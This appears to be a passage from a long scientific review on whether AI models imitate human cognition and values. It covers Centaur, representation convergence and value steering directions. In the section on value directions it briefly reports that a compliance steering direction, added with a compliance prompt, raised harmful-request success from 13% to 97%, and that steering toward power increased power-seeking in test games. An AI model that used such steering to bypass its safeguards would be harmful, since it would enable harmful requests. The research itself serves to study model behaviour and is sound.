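If the blue planet is worth 0.8 and the red planet 0.4, the first ship is worth $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$ and the second 0.68. People use both ways of learning, in different proportions.

Binz and colleagues used fMRI recordings from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices. The task was presented either as a story about magic carpets or in abstract form. Psych-101 contains neither version, although it does contain one about spaceships. They fed the text of each session to Centaur and to Llama, and recorded the models' activity before each choice and after each outcome. They reduced this activity to the principal components that explained 95% of its variance. For each person and brain region, they then fitted a regression to predict brain activity from these components,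 using two blocks of scanning, and tested it on the third.

Centaur's activity predicted the brain recordings significantly better than Llama's in every layer compared. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a critique by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), reports that the highest average correlation was about 0.37 and that the gap between the two models narrowed in deeper layers.

This is a better-controlled test of imitation than the game experiments because it compares the same network, using the same text, before and after it learned to copy people. The researchers never trained the network on brain data. Something in the human choices made its activity more informative about the brain.

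Much of that information may be about the next button press. Centaur's predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with that hand. Binz and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it may also apply to the Shinobi clones.

The results in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex matter more here. The accumbens is part of the striatum, and the original scanning study had found that activity there and in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the reward prediction error. Centaur predicted activity in both regions better than either Llama or the cognitive model did. Llama's input included whether the player had just won, so having that information can't by itself explain Centaur's advantage. Centaur might better represent what the player expected to win, which would be a small step toward representing reward value.

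But a regression can subtract an expectation from an outcome, so Centaur's activity could predict a prediction error even if Centaur never computes one. Centaur also improved on Llama in sensory and motor regions, which suggests that at least part of the gain is unrelated to reward. A stricter test would first give the regression the button presses, the outcomes and a cognitive model's prediction errors, and then check whether adding Centaur's activity improves its predictions in the accumbens.

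It is also unclear whether the training choices had to be human to raise Centaur's brain scores. Centaur had trained on many sessions of the spaceship version, while Llama had not. Researchers could train a second copy of Llama on sessions played by a program that maximizes treasure. If its brain scores rose as much as Centaur's did, the cause would be familiarity with the task rather than copying people.

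A second test used brain recordings of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, a task very different from those in the training data. Pooled over all layers, Centaur's correlation with the brain's language network was 0.007 higher than Llama's (p = 0.045), but no single layer showed a significant difference. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) described the gain as only marginal in the preprint, *Centaur*. In the published paper, they present the test mainly as a check that fine-tuning had not damaged Llama's existing resemblance to brain activity, and the results support little more than that.

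### Reading the task or reading the player

A model can predict choices well without any information about the task. If a player repeats the previous choice 90% of the time, a model that always gives the previous choice a probability of 90% scores 0.33, which is better than Centaur's overall average.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur scored better than the estimated noise ceiling in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later payments. It did this by using patterns that run from one choice to the next, which the estimate leaves out. When the researchers had it predict each response separately, it did only as well as the cognitive models and reached roughly half the ceiling. Its advantage over the cognitive models in these two experiments therefore depended on having seen the person's earlier choices.

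Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, gave Centaur the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur still beat cognitive models on some tasks when given only the choice history, but fell behind them on others when given only the task information. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that ignores the task.

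Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made three altered versions of the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

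Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The first two results are weak evidence for that, because the rest of the text reveals the task. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. Even without instructions, the text of each trial describes the tree's leaves and branches, names the garden, and gives the points that planting the tree earned or would have earned. Most readers would quickly work out the rules. Centaur is also meant to predict people's choices rather than obey orders, and the order to answer J is a poor guide to the choices of people who plainly never received it.

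The result from the version with only choices is harder to dismiss, since that version contains no trees, gardens or points. Still, on every task Centaur did significantly worse with all three versions than with the original text, so it does use some of what Liu and Ding removed. They acknowledge this and present their result as a problem with the current model, not the general approach.

Both critiques cover only four experiments each. Oh and Gobet ran a similar test on 27, using eight of their smaller models instead of Centaur itself. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the text:

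$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. Removing the instructions left 84% of the advantage. With two options, that would move a score of 0.44 to about 0.48. The researchers then kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with phrases like "some points" and "a shape", and retention fell to −12%. With nothing but the choices and a minimal list of options, it was −26%.

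These models clearly use what the participant saw and won. Xie and Zhu's result held in the two sequential tasks they tested, but not on average across the larger set. When Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of past trials, the predictions hardly changed in a task where order was irrelevant, but changed a good deal in one where each question depended on the previous answer.

A model with no information can score at chance by giving every option the same probability, however, so a negative score means that the model was confidently wrong. All these models had trained on complete sessions and may simply have handled the stripped text badly. Measuring how well choice history alone can predict people's choices would require training a new model only on histories.

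Someone's last twenty choices between money now and more money later are good evidence of how patient that person is, so using this history is not always a shortcut. A model could use the choices to estimate the person's patience, or only to detect a run of identical answers. The ablation tests can't easily distinguish between these two uses.

### Playing without a person to follow

Centaur is usually given a long record of a person's earlier choices before it predicts their next one. In three experiments, Binz and colleagues instead fed Centaur its own earlier choices. In a slot machine game called the horizon task, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar machines about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as with people. In a third game, Centaur predicted people's moves correctly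 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35% of the time. Human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who helped review the paper, called Centaur the first model that can do all these kinds of tasks just as a human subject would (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, The New York Times). Namazova and colleagues ran their own simulations, with advice from Binz on how to use the model, and disagree.

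The first task had two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after fifty trials. Centaur predicted another player's choices better than Llama did. When it played by itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. The other player was a simple simulated learner, not a person, so the test doesn't show exactly how far Centaur is from human play. But people do switch after several trials, and a player that never switches fails to adapt to the change, which is what the task tests.

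Namazova and colleagues also repeated the horizon task, in which players get either one or six free choices after four forced ones. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not explore more when it had six, and its choices didn't improve over the six as people's did. This is hard to reconcile with Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur explored similarly to people in the same task. The two teams measured different things, and a player can earn a typical number of points without adjusting to how many choices remain, but this explains only part of the disagreement.

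The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is not in Psych-101. Players sort cards by color, shape or number and have to discover the current rule from feedback, but the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking with an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. On this task, a cognitive model predicted people's choices better than Centaur and also played more like them.

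A slightly wrong prediction does little harm when the next line of text contains the person's real choice. When Centaur plays alone, it doesn't get that correction, so its errors can compound, like those of the cloned driving policy. Centaur can therefore score well on prediction even though it fails to adapt in this setting.

### A memory for 256 digits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur's makers never severely tested it and that it lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Bowers reports in a Science news story that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven (O'Grady, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, 2025). It also gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to.

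The digit recall result is the more serious problem. Psych-101 includes a digit span test, so Centaur's training data contained examples of people forgetting. But Centaur receives the whole list as text and can look back at any part of it, so its memory doesn't have to run out as a person's does. Training can teach it to imitate forgetting on lists like those in the data, but didn't require it to learn why people forget or what they would do with a list of 256 digits.

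The reaction times are weaker evidence, because Centaur writes them as numbers rather than performing the task in real time. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues also used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate response times in Psych-101. The resulting statistical model accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this result mostly reflects how well Centaur predicts choices, since the uncertainty comes from the same probabilities. They are probably right that it is little evidence of how Centaur processes a question.

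In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a theory of memory should rule out some results, such as memories that grow clearer over time. Centaur's design rules out almost nothing, and the same training would probably make it fit data showing such memories. The researchers also note that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments. Participants often saw pictures and had to respond within a time limit, while Centaur read a transcript, so some differences between their behavior and Centaur's may come from the format.

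Bowers and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor would not explain anything. Binz and colleagues partly answer this with an example of how Centaur could help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then examined choices that Centaur had predicted well but this rule had not, and found that people had sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A formula that blends the two strategies fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

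This is a sensible use of a good predictor, but the formula is what explains the choices. The researchers didn't need to know how Centaur made its predictions, and they leave the study of its internal workings for later.

### What Centaur shares with the people it copies

Centaur predicts people's next choices well in familiar kinds of experiments. It is less reliable in new experiments, and it sometimes fails to match people's behavior when it plays alone. The brain recordings add evidence that Centaur and the brain share information, but they don't establish that the two represent situations with the same geometry. The regression can reweight Centaur's activity freely, and the researchers did not compare distances between situations in the network with those in the brain.

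Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that the result means even less. They asked general-purpose chatbots to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the two-step task, and the answers correlated with human recordings at up to 0.93. But the instructions included an example of a typical pattern across those regions, which the chatbots could largely repeat. Centaur's correlation instead measures whether activity in a given region rises and falls at the right moments. The critics also found that chatbots came close to Centaur at predicting choices in the task, but these chatbots could look up which aliens had treasure on the current trial. Without that information, the two that the critics retested did little better than guessing.

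Da Pelo and colleagues' argument about mechanism is more useful. On the standard account, a person playing the two-step task updates values after each outcome, plans using the known routes, remembers the first choice until the reward arrives, and can hold only a few items in mind at once. They credit Centaur only with retaining the first choice until the reward. Its weights stay fixed while it processes a session, so it can't learn by changing its connections as a brain does.

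A network with fixed weights can still compute a running estimate of each ship's value from the text so far and keep it in its activity. This estimate could rise after a treasure, fall after a disappointing result, and drive the next choice. Da Pelo and colleagues judge from Centaur's architecture that it does no explicit planning, but checking this would require looking inside the network.

Researchers could test for matched function by steering Centaur. They would search for a direction in its activity that tracks the estimated value of the blue planet, then increase activity along that direction during a session. If Centaur plans, as people partly do, it should become more likely to choose the ship that usually flies there, and less likely to choose that ship when the routes are reversed. Until someone runs this test, the better predictions of activity in the accumbens are only a reason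 to look for matched function.

Even if Centaur's internal structure resembles human reward learning, it arose differently. A player's estimates change in response to treasure the player receives, through a reward system that existed before the game, whereas Centaur's adapters changed only when it gave a low probability to what somebody else had pressed. Any resemblance must have come from Llama's earlier training on text or from the pattern of human choices.

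The experiment provides even less evidence about personal values. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making tasks, usually done for points, and has no data on participants' personalities. Oh and Gobet observe that it also doesn't track the same individual across experiments. Training on these records therefore could not reward Centaur for connecting how a person acts in one situation with how the same person acts in another, which a representation of that person's honesty would have to do.

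## Whether independently trained models converge on one representation

Ordinary text shows the same people in many situations, which Centaur's training records do not, and many developers have separately trained language models on it. If only a few internal representations make it possible to predict text well, those models should have similar representations, and these might resemble people's for the same reason.

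*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some see only images and others only text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a wallet and a sentence about it are both shadows of the same wallet, so a network trained on enough photographs might recover the same structure as one trained on enough sentences.

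### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Each added task rules out some representations, which is the contravariance principle again. Large networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, while small networks fall short of it in different ways. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, and this bias may grow with size.

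They also work out an idealized case. Suppose a learner must tell pairs of events that happened close together from pairs drawn at random. Apart from a constant, the best representation gives events $a$ and $b$ an inner product of

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If wallets and lost-property desks occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the inner product of their representations is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A learner that sees photographs and one that reads sentences arrive at the same value because both are counting the same events. The proof assumes that each photograph or sentence captures its event completely, which real ones don't. The prediction still roughly holds for color. Language models arrange color words much as people arrange colors by eye, and statistics on which colors occur together in photographs give a similar arrangement.

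### Counting shared neighbors

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues count shared neighbors. For each item $i$ out of $n$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

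Here is an invented example in which each model places six sentences along a line, with $k = 2$.

| Sentence | Position in A | Position in B | Shared neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| She returned the wallet | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| She returned the phone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| She thanked her friend | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| She insulted her friend | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| She stole the wallet | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| She stole the phone | 13 | 21 | 2 |

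The models share 9 of 12 neighbors, for an mKNN score of 0.75. They differ mainly on the insult, which A places with the thefts and B places with the other sentence about a friend. mKNN ignores distances. If the thefts were moved out to 200 and 201 in B, mKNN would still be 0.75, but CKA, the measure of overall arrangement from the brain comparisons, would fall from 0.78 to 0.65.

Huh and colleagues used the measure, with $k = 10$, to compare how vision models arranged 1,024 Wikipedia images with how language models arranged their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

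### Subtracting chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence came from the width and depth of the networks. CKA between two unrelated networks is above zero, and it grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, much as it did for Rahbar's shuffled brain recordings. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 10 layers have 100 pairs of layers to compare and two networks of 30 layers have 900, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high match by chance.

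Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation calibration:

1. Compute the score with each image paired with its own caption. If the score is a maximum over layers, take that maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions so that the pairing is random, and compute the score again in exactly the same way. Use the same shuffle for every layer. Repeat a few hundred times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and find the value $\tau$ that marks the top 5%.
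4. If the real score $s$ is no higher than $\tau$, report zero. Otherwise report $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, which keeps a perfect match at 1.

With the six sentences, one shuffle in ten scores 0.75 by luck, so $\tau$ is 0.75 and the calibrated score is zero. Six sentences are too few to show that the two models agree at all.

Calibration can also remove a trend. If a small model has a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one has a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52, the raw score rises but both calibrated scores are 0.17. Something like this happened when Gröger and colleagues reanalyzed 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. The chance level of mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the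 width of the network, so calibration subtracted little.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks come to agree on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. The researchers found no agreement between networks on distances, even among close neighbors.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. They treat a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the item, such as "wallet" or "theft". If all good models detect the same attributes but weight them differently, two sentences that share many attributes will be close in every model, while the distance between dissimilar sentences will depend on each model's weights and on noise. In support, the researchers extracted attributes from many models and found that these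 often matched better across models than the full representations did.

### Links without lengths

By September 2026, another team was disputing the word "local". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and CKA is global, but mKNN also records only which items are related, while CKA uses numerical distances. To separate the two differences, the team needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models share.

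In the toy example, both trees link the sentences in table order, so all five links match even though the neighbor score is only 0.75. Across the same 204 pairs of real models, the overlap between trees stayed significant after calibration and generally rose with model size, as mKNN did.

You et al. then gave shared links and neighbors less credit when their distances differed between models. At one setting, a 10% difference in distance reduced a link's credit to 0.39, and average scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original level. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to less than 6%. A stricter rule necessarily lowers scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank. They conclude that models converge on structure at every scale, but much less on distances.

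However, the tree reflects less global structure than it seems to. Any minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbor. In the toy trees, four of the five links are of this kind. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such links made up about 88% of the links that real vision and language models share. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the evidence from nearest neighbors.

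### A maximum over layers

Shi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also question whether global agreement disappears. Calibrating a maximum compares the layer that matches best with the layer that has the highest chance level, and these can be different layers. The invented numbers below illustrate what can happen.

| CKA with a vision model | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
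| Score at the best-matching layer | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Threshold at that layer | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Highest threshold at any layer | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Calibrated at the best-matching layer | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Calibrated as a maximum over layers | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The large model matches better at the layer that matters, but its calibrated maximum is lower because some other layer became more likely to match by chance. Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after they calibrated the maximum. The correlation nearly vanished in BLOOMZ, fell to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA and barely changed in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

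That reopens the question of global convergence without settling it. The researchers tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. They had also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to remain after they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it didn't. When they used a simpler normalization for BLOOMZ's activity, larger models matched vision models less well at the middle layer on both CKA and mKNN. Because the trend reversed after a change in preprocessing, it is weak evidence about what networks have in common.

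### How much the newest models share

Measured agreement also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 items to millions and found that agreement dropped when the number of neighbors, $k$, was small and fixed, but held steady when $k$ grew to 1% of the items. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern on photographs with captions. With 256 items, vision and language models shared 9% of their ten nearest neighbors. With 16,384, they shared 0.85%, which is still about fourteen times the chance level. A language model and a vision model may both place a photograph among street scenes but differ on which ten street scenes are closest to it.

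*Back into Plato's Cave* also reports that the advantage of better language models is weaker among recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) traces part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with agreement at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 on long, careful descriptions. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement. With good captions, vision and language models shared over 30% of their neighbors, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Most of what they shared fitted into roughly 100 dimensions, while the language models have 1,536 to 5,120.

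Size does not seem to be the main cause of this agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports scores of 0.118 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and 0.154 at 72 billion. A text model with 109 million parameters scored higher than all of them. It was trained on text that accompanies images, and it learned to predict representations instead of words. The choice of objective can evidently matter more than a several-hundredfold increase in size.

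### Whether brains belong to the pattern

Huh and colleagues briefly cite the brain as further support for convergence. They argue that a brain and a network face the same world, so they should come to represent it in similar ways. López-Cardona and colleagues derived predictions from this argument in their review of 25 fMRI studies. If the proposed causes of convergence are real, larger models and models trained on more tasks or more kinds of data should match the brain better.

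The evidence on model size and training data is mixed. One study found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. But larger models' advantage shrank or reversed in the study that controlled for width, and in another study, models trained on 100 million words matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues count this evidence as support, which seems generous.

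The results on training tasks also conflict. In a comparison of 25 models, training to follow many kinds of instructions improved the match by an average of 6%, but a study that controlled for model size found no significant benefit.

The third prediction had the most support. Models trained on both images and text, or on both video and sound, usually predicted brain activity better than models trained on one kind of input. In one study, the gain appeared in language and social regions but not in visual ones. A shared model of reality would explain the better predictions, but so would the flexibility of encoding models, since a second kind of input gives the regression more features to combine. The review is therefore better evidence of shared information than of shared geometry.

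### From a shared world to shared wants

Even if the hypothesis is right and every capable network ends up with the same model of the world, that wouldn't settle what each network does with it. Like the model-based player in the spaceship game, an agent that plans weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely the outcome is. The world determines only the probabilities. For example, an honest passenger and a thief who each find a wallet may both know that the lost-property desk returns wallets to their owners nine times in ten, and for that reason the passenger takes the wallet there while the thief avoids the desk.

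World models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change after an action, show this separation in practice. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such predictors for five simulated environments, including a maze, a pushing task and a rope, using different pretrained vision networks to supply the visual input. As training went on, predictors with transformer-based vision networks came to share more neighbors, while those with an older convolutional design did not. Li and colleagues then spliced layers of one predictor into another, with a small trained adapter between them. Several of the spliced models could still be used to plan successfully, so the shared structure was usable as well as similar. But the training loss measured only errors in predicting the next state, with no reward or goal, and a separate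 planner chose the actions.

Similarity scores can also completely miss a difference in goals. Suppose two robots have identical world models, plus one coordinate that represents how much the robot wants an outcome. That coordinate is $v$ in one robot and $-v$ in the other, so they want opposite things. Flipping the sign of a coordinate is a reflection, which leaves all distances unchanged, so the two robots would still get a perfect score on mKNN, CKA and tree overlap.

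A defender of the hypothesis can answer that models should converge on human values as facts about humans, because people are part of the world. A good model of a train carriage, for example, has to include what the passengers want, even if one of them is a thief. That seems right for language models, but predicting what the passengers or the thief want is different from wanting it.

Even when treated as facts, values are a hard case for the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two models' representations can match only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. Most of the evidence comes from pairing captions with pictures, which favors things that can be photographed.

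### Shared text and shared methods

Language models' representations agree more with one another than with those of vision models, and values are much easier to describe in text than to show in images. But language models also learn from overlapping collections of text, so two models that place "honesty" near "trust" may do so because they were trained on the same pages.

Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, on common English words. The models agreed more on frequent words, and the results suggested that noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as a poll's error does with the number of respondents. With more text, the models seem to get better estimates of how people use a word. This partly helps imitation, because how people write about honesty reflects what they think of it. But models would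 also converge on the omissions and flattery in what people write about themselves.

Models can also look alike because their developers use the same methods. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to compress and reconstruct their input. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size matched in neighbors or distances within the limits the researchers had set beforehand. With the penalty, runs matched reliably once there was enough data, so the similarity depended on a routine training choice as well as on the data.

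### What a test for values would need

To show convergence on human values, a study would need models that have as little in common as possible, such as base models trained on text in different languages and not yet fine-tuned to behave alike. It would also need evidence about people that doesn't come from the training text, such as their choices or their judgments of which acts are similar. Because people disagree about values, a fair study would test whether a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does.

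The sentences need to be chosen carefully because they tend to group by topic. A sentence about returning a wallet and one about stealing a wallet should differ in little except what they imply about the person. Gröger and colleagues note that their calibration requires restricted shuffles when items come in groups. Here that would mean shuffling wallet sentences only with other wallet sentences, so that agreement about wallets isn't mistaken for agreement about honesty.

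Even a well-controlled match in geometry wouldn't establish what the models represent. Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". An internal state that responds to kind acts might likewise represent kindness, what people praise, or polite wording. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Researchers could test that use with Li and colleagues' splicing method. They would fit an adapter between two models on neutral sentences, carry a direction for the owner's welfare from one to the other, and check whether steering along it changes both models' choices about the wallet in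 the same way.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares language models with people on profiles of ten values. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. The larger commercial models were closest to optimistic, open-minded people, and the smaller open models were more scattered. The study compared only outputs, and fine-tuning could explain the cluster. Still, it shows that models can agree with each other without matching the variety of human values.

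*Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models from several families to rate statements for moral, economic and grammatical value. The researchers projected the models' internal activity onto a direction for each kind of value, and tested what happened when they removed a direction. In many of the models, the three kinds of value were too strongly correlated, as if a well-formed sentence or an expensive object were also morally better. Other models kept them separate. The models differed in size as well as family, so some of the variation may disappear as models improve. For now, the variation is evidence against a single shared representation of value, because the models differ in whether they separate moral value from grammatical and economic value.

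## How language models represent values and morals

Some models represent moral value separately from price and grammar and others don't, but that doesn't settle how a model relates one value to another. To study those relations, researchers have looked inside models for a direction representing each value and compared the directions with Schwartz's circle of values, which tests for matched geometry. They have also steered models along these directions, which is a step toward testing for matched function.

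### Finding a direction for a value

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with three fine-tuned chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 26,334 opening messages people had sent to chatbots, each touching on one of Schwartz's ten values, and generated answers with each model. Another language model then sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, such as benevolence.

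Let $\bar a(r)$ be the activity at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of answer $r$. If $R_+$ is the set of answers that express benevolence and $R_-$ the set that don't, the direction for benevolence is the difference between their averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R_+|}\sum_{r \in R_+} \bar a(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R_-|}\sum_{r \in R_-} \bar a(r).$$

Details that vary at random between answers mostly cancel in the averages. Anything that regularly accompanies benevolence, such as a warm tone or a longer answer, stays in the direction $v$. To steer the model, researchers add $\alpha v$ to its activity at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a model has two units, and their activity averages (3, 2) for benevolent answers and (1, 2) for the others. The direction is the difference, (2, 0), and steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves an activity of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

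Han and colleagues computed a direction for each value twice, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt telling the model to prioritize the value. The two directions partly overlapped, so the researchers computed a shared axis for each value. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the ten shared axes varied most. In Qwen2.5-7B, two components explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions of equal length. The values therefore lie close to a plane, as they would if they were arranged in a circle.

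Values on a flat plane could still be arranged in many ways other than Schwartz's circle. When the researchers rotated and scaled the plane to fit the circle, the fit was fairly good for his four broad groups of values, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7, and better than random placement for the ten separate values. The axes that distinguish prompted from unprompted answers showed no circle.

Steering with these directions changed the models' answers. On Schwartz's six-point questionnaire, Qwen2.5-7B's score for the target value rose by an average of 1.86 points with its own directions and 2.44 with the prompted ones. Directions taken from English also worked on Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean versions. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both.

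The prompted directions were stronger partly because they also encode a tendency to follow instructions. Han and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one and found that the differences pointed in similar directions for all ten values. Adding the average difference to Llama 3.1 8B, along with a prompt that encouraged compliance, raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 13% to 97%.

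### Measuring the match with the circle

The three main models had all been fine-tuned, so their geometry could have come from that stage. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only been pre-trained, with fine-tuned ones. They built about 26,000 questions covering 20 values, which divide the same circle more finely. Each question had one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer.

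They first subtracted the average of all 20 directions, which removes whatever is common to any talk about values, and scaled each result to length 1. The similarity of two values is then the cosine of the angle between them. With 20 values evenly spaced on a circle, neighbors are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a similarity of

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

for values $k$ steps apart the short way round. That is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart, and −1 for opposites. The researchers ranked all 190 pairs by predicted and by measured similarity and correlated the two rankings.

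Subtracting the average forces some similarities below zero. After this step, twenty unrelated directions of equal length would have an average similarity of about −0.05. A negative similarity is therefore weak evidence that two values conflict, and the test depends on which pairs are most and least similar.

| How the directions were found (Qwen3.5-9B) | Rank correlation, base model | Rank correlation, fine-tuned model |
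|---|---|---|
| Raw activity, without contrasting answers | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference between averages of sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimized to produce the desired answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Optimized on preferences between answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. They matched the circle best, at 0.51. This moderate match accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, overstates the certainty because its calculation assumes the 190 pairs are independent, although they come from only 20 directions.

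The base model matched the circle better than the fine-tuned one with every method in the table. This supports the idea that the structure comes from imitation, since it was already present after training on text and later training weakened it. Larger models also matched better within the two families where the researchers varied size. Size mattered less across families, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored below a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

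Some of the match may come from the labels. Many of the arguments behind the questions express several values, and if the same argument counts toward both benevolence and universalism, the directions for those two values will be similar. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample that favored arguments with a single label. The correlations fell but remained significant, and the raw-activity baseline fell too.

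The optimized directions increased the target value about as well as the averaged directions did, but showed almost no trace of the circle. A researcher can therefore change how strongly a model expresses a value using directions that are not arranged like human values, so successful steering does not by itself show that the model shares the human arrangement.

### The circle in answers alone

A model's answers can also form the circle, whether or not its activity does. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of the ten values. They then asked the models over 5 million questions from psychological questionnaires and mixed answers from the different prompts to simulate a population.

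The best mixture followed the proportions in a human study, in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. The researchers represented that group with an unprompted model. They mapped the correlations between values in each simulated population and fitted the map to one from human data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the seven models scored between 0.77 and 0.88.

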